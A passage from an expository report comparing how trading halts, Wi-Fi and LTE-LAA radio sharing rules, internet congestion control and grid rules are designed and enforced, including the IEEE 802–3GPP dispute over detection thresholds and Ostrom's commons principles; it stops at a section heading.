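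The CME's trading pause in 2010 was a defence against stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale lowers the price and can trigger the next stop order, so a group of them behaves like the solar inverters with a common cut-off. The CME's system checked whether the next trades would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. If so, it paused trading but still let people enter, change and cancel orders. Trading then restarted with the same sort of auction that opens each day, which finds one price for all the orders. The pause made programs that react in milliseconds wait while buyers who needed a few seconds joined in.

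Prices recovered right after the pause, but one event is not enough to show that the pause caused the recovery. According to FIA, the gap between buying and selling prices also returned to normal quickly, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, so another large sale could have moved prices just as much.

US exchanges extended pauses to individual shares soon after the crash. Since 2013 they have blocked trades outside a moving price band, which for most large companies is 5% either side of the recent average price. If a share's price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) found that these pauses on Nasdaq interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

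Halts can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US markets had nearly 1,300 trading pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do that safely while some of the shares or funds were paused. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

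A known threshold can cause a rush to sell. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January it closed less than half an hour after opening, because investors who feared being locked in sold as soon as trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule after four days. The US thresholds are further apart, with halts at falls of 7% and 13% and closure at 20%. They stopped share trading on four days in March 2020 without a similar race to the next threshold, although the S&P 500 finished 12% down on one of those days.

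The evidence supports short trading pauses that give buyers time to arrive, with thresholds far enough apart that traders don't have to rush to sell before the next halt. It does not show that a halt can end a price fall that has a real cause.

### Limits on orders that never trade

Exchanges also limit how many orders a firm can send in relation to the trades it makes. High-frequency traders often enter and cancel orders many times before one of them trades, which takes up the exchange's capacity. The EU's RTS 9 requires venues to calculate two ratios for each member and each instrument after every session:

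- by number, (orders / transactions) − 1
- by volume, (total size of orders / total size of transactions) − 1

A firm that sends 1,000 orders and makes 20 trades has an order-to-trade ratio of 49 by number (1,000 ÷ 20 − 1). Each venue sets its own maximum ratio, and EU law lets venues charge more for orders that firms later cancel.

Limits on order-to-trade ratios would not have caught Knight, whose ratio would have been low because its router sent millions of orders that did trade. The limits are closer to a rule against overloading the exchange's computers, and it is doubtful that they improve trading. Malinova, Park and Riordan found in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* that when Canada began charging by the message in 2012, the number of orders, trades and cancellations fell by 30%, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. Friederich and Payne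 found in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity* (2015) that a similar Italian charge left fewer orders available to trade against.

In *Throttling Hyperactive Robots* (2018), Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found no clear change in liquidity after the Oslo Stock Exchange began charging firms that sent more than 70 orders per trade. The exchange did not count orders that stayed open for at least a second or improved the best price. This may explain why its charge did not cause the damage seen in Canada, where the charge applied to every message, including those that kept a useful offer up to date.

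## Sharing unlicensed radio bands between Wi-Fi and LTE

No central body can halt all radio devices at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading. Mobile operators pay for exclusive use of certain frequencies, but unlicensed bands are open to any equipment that meets the regulator's limits. In the US, users of these bands must not cause harmful interference to licensed services and must accept any interference they receive. Wi-Fi developed in two unlicensed bands, around 2.4 and 5 gigahertz (GHz).

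Around 2014, mobile operators began planning to add download capacity to LTE, the 4G phone standard, by also using the 5 GHz band. IEEE 802, the committee that writes the Wi-Fi standard, therefore had to deal with 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile phones. Each body's rules worked among its own devices. The two agreed on most of a common procedure, but not on how faint a signal should make a device wait before transmitting.

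### How Wi-Fi devices take turns

Wi-Fi relies on listen before talk, the rule that a radio must find the channel free before it transmits. Nikolich (2015), in *In response to FCC Public Notice DA 15-516*, set out the details for the US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), on behalf of IEEE 802. A device may send at once if the channel is free and it has already completed the random wait that follows its last transmission. Otherwise it goes through these steps:

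1. It waits until the channel is free, and then for a further fixed period, which is 43 microseconds for ordinary data.
2. It draws a random whole number from 0 to 15 and counts down by one for every 9 microseconds that the channel stays free. If another device starts transmitting, it stops counting and resumes once the channel has been free for the fixed period again.
3. At zero, it transmits for a few milliseconds at most.
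4. If the receiver's acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the sender assumes a collision and draws its next number from 0 to 31, then from 0 to 63, and so on up to 1,023. A success takes the range back to 0 to 15.

A collision happens when two devices' countdowns reach zero together. If ten devices each draw a number from 0 to 15, there is about a 28% chance that two or more share the lowest. If they draw from 0 to 63, the chance is about 8%. Wi-Fi devices cannot count their neighbours, so they treat a collision as a sign of crowding and draw from a wider range next time, much as internet hosts back off exponentially when their packets go missing. Voice calls wait less and draw from 0 to 3, in return for a shorter turn.

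### LTE-U's duty cycle

On its licensed frequencies, an LTE base station decides which phones transmit and when, so it doesn't need to check whether other devices are using the channel. If it transmits the same way in a shared band, it has a large advantage over Wi-Fi devices, which listen before transmitting. In *Enhancing LAA/Wi-Fi Coexistence via Concurrent Transmissions and Interference Cancellation*, Guo, Li and Xiao cite an earlier simulation in which LTE lost little throughput from sharing a channel, while Wi-Fi lost a great deal.

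The chip maker Qualcomm proposed a remedy that needed no change to the LTE standard. Its *LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum* (2014) describes LTE-U, a system in which a small base station first looks for the emptiest channel. If every channel is in use, the station measures Wi-Fi activity for up to 200 milliseconds. It then transmits for part of a repeating cycle, which can last a few hundred milliseconds, and stays silent for the rest. It transmits for less of the cycle when Wi-Fi is busier.

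LTE-U listened to the channel, but not before each transmission, so its turn could start in the middle of a Wi-Fi packet. The Wi-Fi sender would then treat the lost packet as a collision and wait longer before sending again. Qualcomm acknowledged that LTE-U's long cycle adds delay and planned to keep LTE-U off the channels that Wi-Fi uses for urgent traffic.

In Qualcomm's laboratory, an LTE link and a Wi-Fi link that could not interfere with each other ran at 73 and 77 megabits per second. When they shared a channel without the duty cycle, LTE got 70 and Wi-Fi got 24. With the duty cycle, they got 50 and 49. This was a favourable test, with one link of each type and the LTE signal confined to the secondary half of the Wi-Fi channel. Qualcomm's simulation of a crowded area better shows which users lose speed. Without the duty cycle, the median Wi-Fi user's speed rose 40% because the LTE cells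 finished transmitting sooner, but users at the fifth percentile fell to 35% of their earlier speed. With the duty cycle, those users kept most of their speed. Qualcomm ran these tests itself and stood to sell the chips.

### What LAA copied from Wi-Fi

3GPP's system, LTE-LAA (licensed-assisted access), listens before each transmission. 3GPP froze the first version, which covered only downloads, in March 2016. Fierce Network quoted Dino Flore, who chaired 3GPP's radio group and worked for Qualcomm, calling the scheme "conservative" and similar to Wi-Fi's.

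A rule that only required LAA devices to listen before transmitting would not have been enough. European rules at the time allowed a device to draw its waiting time from a range that never grew. *Wi-Fi vs EU LBT* (2014), from the cable industry's laboratory CableLabs, simulated a million chances to transmit on a channel shared by Wi-Fi devices and LAA devices using the fixed range. Wi-Fi's rate of successful transmissions was 77% lower than beside a second Wi-Fi network when there were 15 devices on each side, and 88% lower when there were 20. With four or fewer on each side, both did better than two Wi-Fi networks would have. After each collision, the Wi-Fi devices drew from a wider range and the LAA devices did not, so the LAA devices finished waiting first more and more often.

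CableLabs also had an interest, because cable companies run large Wi-Fi networks. Its simulated devices always had data to send. But its explanation of the mechanism is sound, and 3GPP chose a range that doubles. The 2017 edition of the European standard dropped the fixed range.

LAA's doubling rule differs from Wi-Fi's. A Wi-Fi device doubles its range of random waiting times as soon as one acknowledgement fails to arrive. An LAA base station does so only when at least 80% of the responses report failure, and those responses arrive more than 4 milliseconds after the collision.

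LAA also had to start data transmissions at fixed points half a millisecond apart. A base station that won the channel between two of these points had to either stay silent and risk losing the channel, or send a meaningless signal to keep others off. IEEE 802 wanted 3GPP to rule out such blocking signals. 3GPP replied that its standard didn't require them and that makers could decide whether to use them.

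### The three thresholds

A device treats a channel as free when any signal it detects there is weaker than a set threshold. Engineers measure signal strength in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which each drop of 10 means a tenth of the power. A signal at −62 dBm carries less than a billionth of a watt.

Wi-Fi devices use two signal thresholds to decide when to wait before transmitting, as IEEE 802 (2016) explained to 3GPP. Every Wi-Fi packet starts with a preamble, a known pattern that other Wi-Fi devices can recognise even when it is faint. They must wait if they detect a preamble at −82 dBm or above. For any other signal, they measure only its energy and wait if it is −62 dBm or above. LAA measures only energy. A base station transmitting at 200 milliwatts (23 dBm) or more must wait if it detects anything above −72 dBm. The threshold rises as the transmitter's power falls, up to −62 dBm at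 20 milliwatts.

| Strength of arriving signal | Wi-Fi device, if the signal is Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi device, if the signal is LAA | LAA base station, for either signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 dBm | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| −67 dBm | Waits | Transmits | Waits |
| −77 dBm | Waits | Transmits | Transmits |

*For an LAA base station at 200 milliwatts or more. Some Wi-Fi devices wait for even weaker Wi-Fi signals than the standard requires.*

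Each side could point to a signal level at which the other behaved badly. When signals were received at −67 dBm, LAA gave way to Wi-Fi, but Wi-Fi did not give way to LAA. At −77 dBm, LAA transmitted over Wi-Fi signals that any Wi-Fi device would have given way to. In open air, a tenfold difference in received power corresponds to roughly three times the distance, so the threshold also determined how many neighbours each device had to give way to.

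### The letters between IEEE 802 and 3GPP

At a workshop in Beijing in August 2015, IEEE 802 asked 3GPP to adopt Wi-Fi's timing and random wait, and to choose between two ways of listening. LAA could hold off whenever it detected energy above −77 dBm, or it could detect Wi-Fi preambles at −82 dBm and use Wi-Fi's looser −62 dBm threshold for all other signals. IEEE 802 admitted that the preamble option was not strictly technology-neutral, since LAA equipment would have to include part of a Wi-Fi receiver. It also proposed a neutral laboratory for testing real LAA and Wi-Fi devices, and complained that 3GPP had no formal way for outsiders to review its drafts. Earlier that year, 3GPP had told IEEE 802 that the best way to influence 3GPP's work was to take part in it.

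IEEE 802 sent twelve comments on the LAA specification in March 2016. In May, 3GPP accepted several corrections to the random wait but refused to change the −72 dBm threshold. It said its simulations had shown fair sharing, and asked IEEE 802 to adopt −72 dBm for 802.11ax, the next generation of Wi-Fi. It also promised tests with several devices at once, including cases where the Wi-Fi signal reaching the LAA equipment was below the threshold.

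IEEE 802's *Review of 3GPP LAA Specification Rel. 13* (2016), sent that August, listed two of the twelve comments as fully resolved and four as having no consensus. Its main objection was that in 3GPP's indoor simulations, the median Wi-Fi signal reached its receiver at −48 dBm, much stronger than in measurements of real networks. A receiver with a −48 dBm signal can tolerate interference at −72 dBm, which is 250 times weaker. If the signal is −75 dBm, the same interference is twice as strong as the signal and prevents reception. The model therefore left out most of the users whom a lax threshold would hurt.

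3GPP's criterion was that an LAA network should not degrade Wi-Fi more than another Wi-Fi network would. Researchers proposed nearly the same test of harm for internet senders three years later. The criterion is reasonable, but whether a network meets it depends on which links the testers include.

In November 2016, IEEE 802 declined to lower its own threshold to −72 dBm for 802.11ax. Under the lower threshold, new Wi-Fi devices would still have had to wait for preambles at −82 dBm, and also for fainter LAA signals, while billions of older Wi-Fi devices continued to use −62 dBm. The first devices to follow the stricter rule would have got less airtime than all their neighbours. IEEE 802 asked again for preamble detection in the next version of LAA, and 3GPP refused the same month.

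In early 2017, IEEE 802 estimated that the promised tests were about 30% complete, with almost no agreement on the cases below the threshold. It asked 3GPP to confirm that 3GPP would run the tests before operators deployed LAA. The reply, circulated in Stephens (2017), *Liaison statement from 3GPP TSG RAN WG1 & WG4 to IEEE 802*, did not confirm this. 3GPP's working groups expected to finish the test document in June, but said it was outside their scope to comment on when anyone would carry out the tests, or on certification.

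The specification did contain simpler tests for single devices, covering the energy threshold, the longest transmission and the shortest pause. The threshold test allowed an error of 4 dB, so equipment could pass even if it ignored everything below −68 dBm, which is 2.5 times the power of the permitted −72 dBm. In its defence, 3GPP pointed out that −72 dBm was an upper limit. A base station could lower its own threshold to suit its surroundings and could set a phone's as low as −85 dBm, although 3GPP doubted that phones could work reliably at that level.

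### What university researchers found

Research outside the two industries supports neither side's threshold. *Analytical Modeling of Wi-Fi and LTE-LAA Coexistence* (Mehrnoush, Sathya and colleagues, 2018) extended the standard mathematical model of Wi-Fi throughput to include the energy threshold and checked it on laboratory hardware. Guo and colleagues, with public funding from the US and China, studied whether devices sometimes wait too much. They simulated one LAA base station and one Wi-Fi access point. With thresholds of −72 and −62 dBm, the two took turns and together used 92% of the channel. With thresholds of about −40 dBm, both transmitted at once and together delivered 160% of what one could have sent alone.

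This worked because the receivers could subtract the unwanted signal from the wanted one, which ordinary phones and laptops may not be able to do. The best threshold also changed with the position of the devices. 3GPP conceded that any single threshold would be wrong in some places, but a standard still needs a single threshold that a laboratory can check.

### Regulators in Europe, Japan and the US

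Regulators in Europe, Japan and India required equipment to listen before transmitting, which ruled out LTE-U as Qualcomm first designed it. Japan also limited each transmission to 4 milliseconds. The US, China and South Korea did not require equipment to listen first. Verizon and T-Mobile wanted to use LTE-U in the US because they could deploy it without waiting for 3GPP to finish its own standard, LAA. Analysts expected LTE-U to have a head start of six months or more.

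The United States had no listening rule to enforce, so the dispute there moved to testing. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the trade association that certifies Wi-Fi products, wrote a plan for testing LTE-U equipment beside Wi-Fi, and the two camps argued for much of 2016 over how long this was taking. The Alliance published the plan that September. In February 2017 the FCC approved the first LTE-U base stations, which makers had agreed to test for coexistence although no rule required it. The makers had a reason to settle because the equipment, like any radio, needed FCC approval before sale. IEEE 802 asked 3GPP whether the Alliance's tests might also cover LAA, but 3GPP considered its own tests sufficient.

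LTE-U was approved, but according to a later IEEE 802 summary, it no longer seems to have any market relevance, even in the US. LAA was probably the better investment for manufacturers because they could also sell it in countries that require devices to listen before transmitting.

Europe had the stricter rule but argued longer over what it should say. For many years the 5 GHz standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, let Wi-Fi comply by following the IEEE standard. Some members objected that this favoured one technology, and the dispute slowed the next revision. In January 2020 the Wi-Fi working group, IEEE 802.11 (2020), described a draft that would have let any technology use either way of listening, which the group expected to work well. According to IEEE 802, the eventual compromise accepted Wi-Fi's own method only for generations up to 802.11ax.

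This meant that 802.11be, sold as Wi-Fi 7, would have to wait for weaker signals than older Wi-Fi devices in the same room did, as IEEE 802 had feared in 2016. Wi-Fi engineers discussed switching off the new mode at 5 GHz where this mattered, or asking ETSI to relax the limit to −62 dBm. IEEE 802 records include a remark that the mobile industry would probably be delighted with a relaxation, presumably because its equipment could then transmit over stronger signals too.

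### 5G and the 6 GHz band

NR-U, the 5G version of LAA, waits a random time before transmitting, much as Wi-Fi does, and still detects other transmissions only by their energy. Regulators began opening the 6 GHz band to unlicensed devices in 2020. The band had no old Wi-Fi devices to protect, so IEEE 802 lost its best argument for keeping Wi-Fi's energy-detection threshold at −62 dBm.

According to IEEE 802, two companies focused on mobile networks proposed that Wi-Fi give up its preamble method at 6 GHz in Europe. ETSI's committee decided in 2020 that every technology there would use energy detection at −72 dBm, according to IEEE 802.11's *Proposed resolution for CID 24001*. Europe's rule for 6 GHz thus combines Wi-Fi's way of waiting with LAA's threshold, and a Wi-Fi device no longer has to wait for Wi-Fi signals below that threshold. The IEEE 802.11 working group thought sharing would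 generally work better if all systems also detected preambles, but accepted that the best method depends on the situation.

The Wi-Fi side was not well prepared for this argument. At a workshop in July 2019, an Ericsson engineer asked whether the group designing 802.11ax had ever studied sharing 6 GHz with other technologies. The recorded answer was "No" (IEEE 802.11, 2019). A Cisco engineer had suggested a better preamble for the new band, but there was no time to design one because demand for products was too urgent.

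The US opened the whole 6 GHz band, from 5.925 to 7.125 GHz, to unlicensed use. FCC's *Unlicensed Use of the 6 GHz Band* (2026) reports that low-power indoor access points must use a "contention-based protocol", meaning some procedure for taking turns. The FCC had not required this at 5 GHz.

However, listening cannot protect every user of the band, which also carries microwave links for railways, pipelines and power grids, with some 32,000 licences in its lowest part alone. A device near the receiving end of a link may detect nothing, because the transmitter is far away and its beam is narrow. More powerful access points must therefore report their position to a database, which returns the frequencies they may use. The FCC has had no reports of harmful interference to microwave receivers from these access points since the first databases began commercial operation in February 2024, according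 to the Federal Register (2026) notice of its latest order. The order, in force since April 2026, adds a class of portable devices that download maps of forbidden zones and check for updates daily.

Britain has chosen the same solution for sharing between Wi-Fi and mobile networks. Ofcom, the regulator, had earlier proposed that Wi-Fi devices should sense a mobile network and react to it. The CEPT, which coordinates Europe's radio regulators, notes that all the European studies of that idea assumed that devices detect mobile signals perfectly and left out the difficulties of real equipment. Ofcom's *Expanding access to the 6 GHz band* (2026), published in July, gives Wi-Fi priority from 6,425 to 6,585 megahertz (MHz) and mobile networks priority from 6,585 to 7,125 MHz. Wi-Fi may use the mobile part only under the control of a database, which can withdraw frequencies as operators build their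 networks. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom Adopt Shared Upper 6GHz Band for UK Mobile and Wi-Fi Networks*, reports that mobile use will not begin until after 2030.

The European Union may give Wi-Fi less spectrum. Its spectrum advisers recommended in November 2025 that the same 540 MHz go to licensed mobile services, according to ABI Research's *Upper 6 GHz Band Looks Increasingly Out of Reach*. A draft CEPT report examines whether very low-power Wi-Fi could still use those frequencies without priority. The GSMA, the mobile industry's association, claims in *Mobile ecosystem ready to maximise use of 6 GHz* that countries with over 80% of the world's population back mobile use of the upper part of the band.

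For now, Wi-Fi has the 6 GHz band largely to itself. Bubley (2026), in *New research shows 6GHz Wi-Fi is growing fast*, reports that Wi-Fi use of the band is growing quickly in the US and more slowly in Europe, while mobile deployment has barely begun. Few people have therefore seen NR-U and Wi-Fi compete for a 6 GHz channel outside a laboratory or a simulation. *Coexistence analysis of Wi-Fi 6E and 5G NR-U* (2025) simulated the two in a dense residential area, varying settings including the energy threshold to look for a fair combination. In November 2025, the agenda of IEEE 802.11's *Coexistence (Coex) Standing Committee* included interference between NR-U and Wi-Fi at 6 GHz, and creating a study group for a coexistence standard covering both the 5 and 6 GHz bands.

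## How compliance is secured without a central owner

A radio that ignored neighbouring radios would get more airtime, and an internet sender that never halved its window could get more bandwidth. The owner of a badly set inverter gains nothing from the fault, but correcting it costs money and mostly benefits other people. Rules for shared environments therefore need some means of enforcement, which differs across the four fields.

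| | Internet | Electricity grids | Exchanges | Unlicensed radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quantity | Capacity of a link and its queue | Balance of supply and demand, local voltage | Orders available to trade against | Airtime on a channel |
| Warning signal | Lost packets, rising delay | Frequency and voltage | Price moves, a firm's own orders and positions | Energy on the channel, missing acknowledgements |
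| Required response | Send less | Stay connected and adjust power gradually | Block orders beyond a limit, or stop | Wait a random time, then longer after failures |
| Who writes the rule | IETF | Engineering bodies, grid operators, regulators | Regulators and exchanges | IEEE 802, 3GPP, ETSI and regulators |
| Who tests | Developers and researchers | Laboratories, owners and grid operators | Mostly the trading firm | Laboratories, before sale |
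| Who can cut a system off | Network operators, who rarely do | Grid operator, for large plants | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Regulator, after finding the device |
| Who pays for a mistake | Mostly other users of the link | Customers, and sometimes the owner | Mostly the firm | Neighbours, and the operator if caught |

Trading firms have the strongest motive to avoid accidents because they bear most of the loss, as Knight Capital did in 2012. The owner of an internet sender that doesn't slow down during congestion may lose nothing, so the internet needs outside enforcement more, although it has the least of it.

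### Defaults and social pressure

Most people use whichever congestion control algorithm came with their operating system, so the IETF's rules took hold once a few groups of developers had adopted them. But defaults can also spread an algorithm the IETF has not approved, as happened with CUBIC in Linux. They also rely on developers caring about the whole network. In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) expected vendors to tune their software for their own customers in ways that harmed everyone else, and saw signs of this in one popular make of workstation. Nagle compared this behaviour to that of telephone equipment, banned in Brazil, that rapidly redialled failed calls and tied up the exchanges.

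Network engineers could also put pressure on one another while there were few of them. In the early 1980s, Nagle contacted the administrators of ARPANET hosts that had repeatedly congested the gateways. In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall (1998) thought the internet had grown too large for this. They accepted that no vendor would want a reputation for harming the network, but did not think that was enough. Citing Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation, they argued that users will go on cooperating only if cheating does not benefit them in the long run. Internet users do not know who else is on a congested link, so they cannot punish cheats themselves, and routers would have to do it.

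### Routers that penalise senders

Late in 1983, a faulty ARPANET host began resending the same packet as fast as the network would accept it. The host saturated the gateway to Ford's network, ignored the gateway's warnings, and effectively cut Ford off from the ARPANET for several hours, until it crashed. Nagle concluded that a gateway should be able to disconnect a host that ignores its warnings, but admitted that such hosts would be difficult to detect. He also suggested a milder measure, dropping the newest packet from whichever host had the most packets waiting. Floyd returned to the idea of disconnection in 2000.

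Floyd and Fall turned the idea into tests that a router could apply to the heaviest flows (streams of packets, such as a single TCP connection) when a link is congested:

- A flow is not TCP-friendly if it sends faster than the formula for TCP allows. The router does the calculation with its own loss rate, the largest packet size and the shortest round trip that any flow on the link could have.
- A flow is unresponsive if the loss rate more than quadruples and the flow still sends at 90% or more of its earlier rate. By the formula, a TCP sender should have halved its rate.
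- A flow takes a disproportionate share if it uses more than ln(3*n*)/*n* of the bandwidth, where *n* is the number of flows losing packets, and also sends fast for the level of congestion. The limit is 90% of the link for two flows, 34% for ten and 6% for a hundred.

The router would restrict a flow that met any of these criteria until its behaviour improved or the congestion ended. A sender that follows every rule can still meet the third criterion, for instance because its round trip is unusually short, so Floyd and Fall wanted the router to treat such flows gently.

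The tests miss many violations. The first test allows almost any rate on a short link because the router does not have the flow's real round-trip time. The second test works only when the loss rate changes. Encryption can prevent a router from telling flows apart. A program can also divide its traffic among five connections. One lost packet then cuts its total rate by only 10%, while the five connections together speed up by five packets per round trip. A router could counter this by treating all traffic between the same two computers as one flow.

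Routers never began to enforce TCP-friendliness in general. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) says that it is hard to enforce and that the big companies no longer follow it. The paper lists Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify as sending significant portions of their traffic with BBR. Strict enforcement would also have penalised CUBIC and BBR on long, fast paths.

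### Fair queueing

Nagle's 1985 memo described congestion as a tragedy of the commons, in which each host gains by sending more, but the combined traffic can make the network collapse. It sorted the remedies into three kinds. Agreements to behave well tend to break down as the number of players grows. Orders from an authority work only if good behaviour is easy to define and monitor, which Nagle doubted for internet hosts. The third is to change the rules so that good behaviour is in each host's own interest.

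Fair queueing gives each host a reason to limit its own traffic. A router normally keeps one queue for each outgoing link, and the host that sends the most packets gets the most bandwidth. With fair queueing, the router keeps a separate queue for each host and sends one packet from each in turn. If ten busy hosts share the link, each gets a tenth of it, and a host that sends more than its share only lengthens its own queue. A host then does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting at each router, which is also good for the network.

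In Floyd and Fall's simulations, giving senders equal turns held an unresponsive sender to roughly a quarter of a link that it shared with three TCP connections. Equal turns helped much less when three unresponsive senders shared the link with one TCP connection and a slower link further on discarded most of the unresponsive senders' packets. Useful traffic then fell to 35% of normal, compared with 10% under a single queue. Kelly, Floyd and Shenker (2003), in *Patterns of Congestion Collapse*, also found that greedy senders could settle at high loss rates despite fair queueing if other traffic on the link came in bursts.

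Nagle pointed out that a malicious host could forge many source addresses and claim a turn for each. He also recommended the method mainly for entry points to a network, since a router in the middle handles packets from too many hosts. Mishra, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Congestion Control Heterogeneity on the Internet with Approximate Performance Isolation*, still consider one queue per flow impractical at internet scale. Their system, Santa, uses a handful of queues and sorts flows by how many packets each keeps waiting, so that aggressive senders compete with one another. Senders do not have to declare what they want, so they cannot lie about it. In a test of the principle with six algorithms on a 300-megabit link, three queues came close to the results of six. Santa leaves alone very short flows, which made up 90% of the flows in the traffic records the team analysed.

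Brown and colleagues would divide congested links according to who pays. Contracts between users and internet providers are not based on flows, so they see no reason to give each flow an equal share. Their scheme gives each customer a weight based on the customer's access agreement. A congested router first divides the link among the neighbouring networks that send it traffic, then divides each network's share among that network's customers, and so on back towards the senders. Each user decides how to split the resulting share among programs. Senders could then use almost any algorithm that avoided persistent heavy losses. This requirement would still be a behavioural norm, but a much looser one than TCP-friendliness. So far, Brown and colleagues have tested the scheme only in simulations and on emulated networks.

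### When selfish senders were harmless

How much enforcement the internet needs depends on what selfish senders would do. Shenker used a simple model in *Making Greed Work in Networks* to show that the outcome depends crucially on how routers serve their queues. In 2002, Akella, Seshan and colleagues asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* whether the network would still run efficiently if every sender adjusted its congestion control to maximise its own throughput. They examined efficiency at Nash equilibria, states in which no sender can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

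The equilibria were reasonably efficient when senders recovered from losses as Reno does and routers simply dropped packets that arrived at a full queue. With SACK, a newer recovery method, they were very inefficient, even if routers used RED, which drops some packets at random before the queue is full. This is probably because losses hurt SACK senders less. A Reno sender that loses several packets at once often has to stop until its timer expires, which is an unintended penalty for overfilling the queue. A SACK sender learns which packets arrived and resends only the missing ones.

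Akella and colleagues found that a simple change to the routers restored efficiency without fair queueing. The change builds on a method called CHOKe, in which a router with a long queue compares each new packet with one picked at random from the queue and drops both if they belong to the same flow. A flow that fills half the queue therefore loses about half of its new packets this way, and a flow with 1% of the queue loses about 1%. The router does not need to keep records on any flow.

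Self-interest may also limit the spread of an aggressive algorithm. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) predicted that CUBIC and BBR would reach an equilibrium mix in which nobody gains by switching, so BBR would be unlikely to replace CUBIC completely in the near future. It had not done so by 2026. Such a mix is stable but not good for its users. When one CUBIC flow and one BBR flow shared a link in the Santa team's tests, CUBIC lost throughput and BBR had longer delays.

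### Network circuit breakers

Some traffic, such as a telephone line carried over the internet at a fixed rate, cannot slow down. Other traffic travels inside tunnels, where the operator often cannot see whether the senders follow the rules. For these cases the IETF recommends a circuit breaker, which *Network Transport Circuit Breakers* (Fairhurst, 2017) describes as a protection of last resort.

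1. One meter counts the packets entering the tunnel and another counts those leaving it, over periods of seconds or tens of seconds.
2. The breaker trips if losses exceed a threshold in several periods, for example 10% in three periods running.
3. It then stops all the traffic that contributed to the congestion, or cuts it to a tenth or less.
4. An operator usually has to switch the traffic back on.

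The measuring periods must be longer than ordinary congestion control takes to react, so that the breaker does not trip while TCP senders are already slowing down. The breaker's reaction is much harsher than TCP's halving because the overload has lasted longer.

The breaker should treat repeated loss of measurement reports as a sign of congestion only if the reports travel along the same path as the traffic. If they travel separately, this rule could let a fault in the reporting system shut down a healthy service. Fairhurst also requires protection against forged reports, since an attacker could use them to trip the breaker.

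Trading pauses end automatically, but a person usually has to reset a network circuit breaker, because heavy packet loss over several periods tends to mean that something is broken.

### Certificates, contracts and liability

Grid operators have more power than internet providers to enforce rules, at least over large plants. To connect a plant, its owner must accept a contract, supply a model of the plant and pass tests, and the operator can later limit the plant's output. The output limit on the West Murray solar farms gave their owners good reason to help find a fix.

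Compliance among small devices is secured mainly through certificates, because few operators visit a rooftop after installation. Certificates ensure that devices comply with the test, whether or not the test is good, as with the UL 1741 certificate at Odessa. Money can help secure compliance after installation, as it did in the German retrofit. The threat of disconnection is weaker where network operators cannot control small systems remotely.

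On exchanges, liability passes along a chain. Only members may send orders directly, and they answer for their clients' orders. An exchange can reject an order or suspend the member that sent it, and a regulator can fine that member afterwards. Each party therefore has a reason to restrain the next one. The rules are also easier to enforce because every order comes from an account with a known owner.

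### Radio approval and weather radar

Radio regulators do most of their enforcement before sale. In the US, a laboratory measures a Wi-Fi device's power, frequencies and any required sharing behaviour, and nobody may sell the device without approval. In the EU, a maker that follows the recognised standards can usually declare compliance itself. Neither system controls how an owner changes the settings later.

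Interference with airport weather radars, which warn pilots of dangerous winds, showed the weakness of this approach. The radars use frequencies between 5,600 and 5,650 MHz, in the middle of a band that the US opened to unlicensed devices. American rules require these devices to listen for radar pulses for 60 seconds before using a channel in that band. A device that detects radar must leave the channel within 10 seconds and stay off it for 30 minutes. From about 2009, US authorities traced interference with the radars to outdoor equipment run by wireless internet providers, some of whom had not switched on the radar check.

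The offenders were unusually easy to find, because a strong transmitter appears on a weather radar's display as a streak pointing towards the transmitter. FCC agents could follow that direction and inspect the equipment. Most cases involved administrative fines, not criminal prosecution. In 2015 the FCC proposed fining the provider Towerstream $202,000 for interfering with radars in New York and Florida. The FCC had already told manufacturers in 2014 to secure their software so that users could not easily make a device break the limits it was approved under.

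Two neighbours whose Wi-Fi networks slow each other down get no such help. Unlicensed users must accept interference, and neither neighbour can tell from a missing acknowledgement whose device caused the collision.

### Ostrom's commons

Nagle expected cooperative solutions to fail in large groups. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities where such solutions had lasted for centuries, including Swiss villages with shared pastures and Spanish farmers with shared irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified features these communities shared. They set clear limits on who could use the resource, suited their rules to local conditions, and let most users help change them. Users, or people accountable to them, monitored compliance. Penalties started small and grew with the seriousness of the offence. The communities also had cheap ways to settle disputes,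 and governments left them free to organise.

In the Spanish systems, farmers took water in turn. The farmer waiting for a turn watched the one finishing, so monitoring took almost no extra effort. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows could keep half of the fine.

Exchanges fit Ostrom's findings on sanctions best. A firm that breaks the rules may first have an order rejected, then pay a charge or fine, and finally lose its access. However, regulators and exchanges do most of the monitoring, and regulators impose many of the rules. Large power plants fit partly, because grid operators can ask for a correction, then limit a plant's output, and then disconnect it. The German solar owners had little part in writing the rules, and their neighbours could not notice a badly set inverter.

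Anyone can help make the internet's rules through the IETF, but the internet has few graduated sanctions, penalties that increase with the severity of the violation. When a single shared queue is full, it drops packets from senders that follow the rules as well as those that don't. Fair queueing comes closer to a graduated sanction, because a host's delay grows with the amount by which it exceeds its share. A circuit breaker adds a harsher penalty for persistent overload. Researchers do most of the monitoring of compliance.

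Unlicensed radio fits Ostrom's account of cooperation worst. It has no closed group of users, because anybody with approved equipment may enter the band. The groups that wrote the rules for Wi-Fi and LAA also had no common body to settle their dispute over thresholds. Ostrom limited her study to resources with between about 50 and 15,000 users, so her findings give only weak grounds for expecting billions of devices to cooperate. The few dozen companies and standards groups that design those devices are perhaps a better comparison.

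### Conditions under which a norm has held

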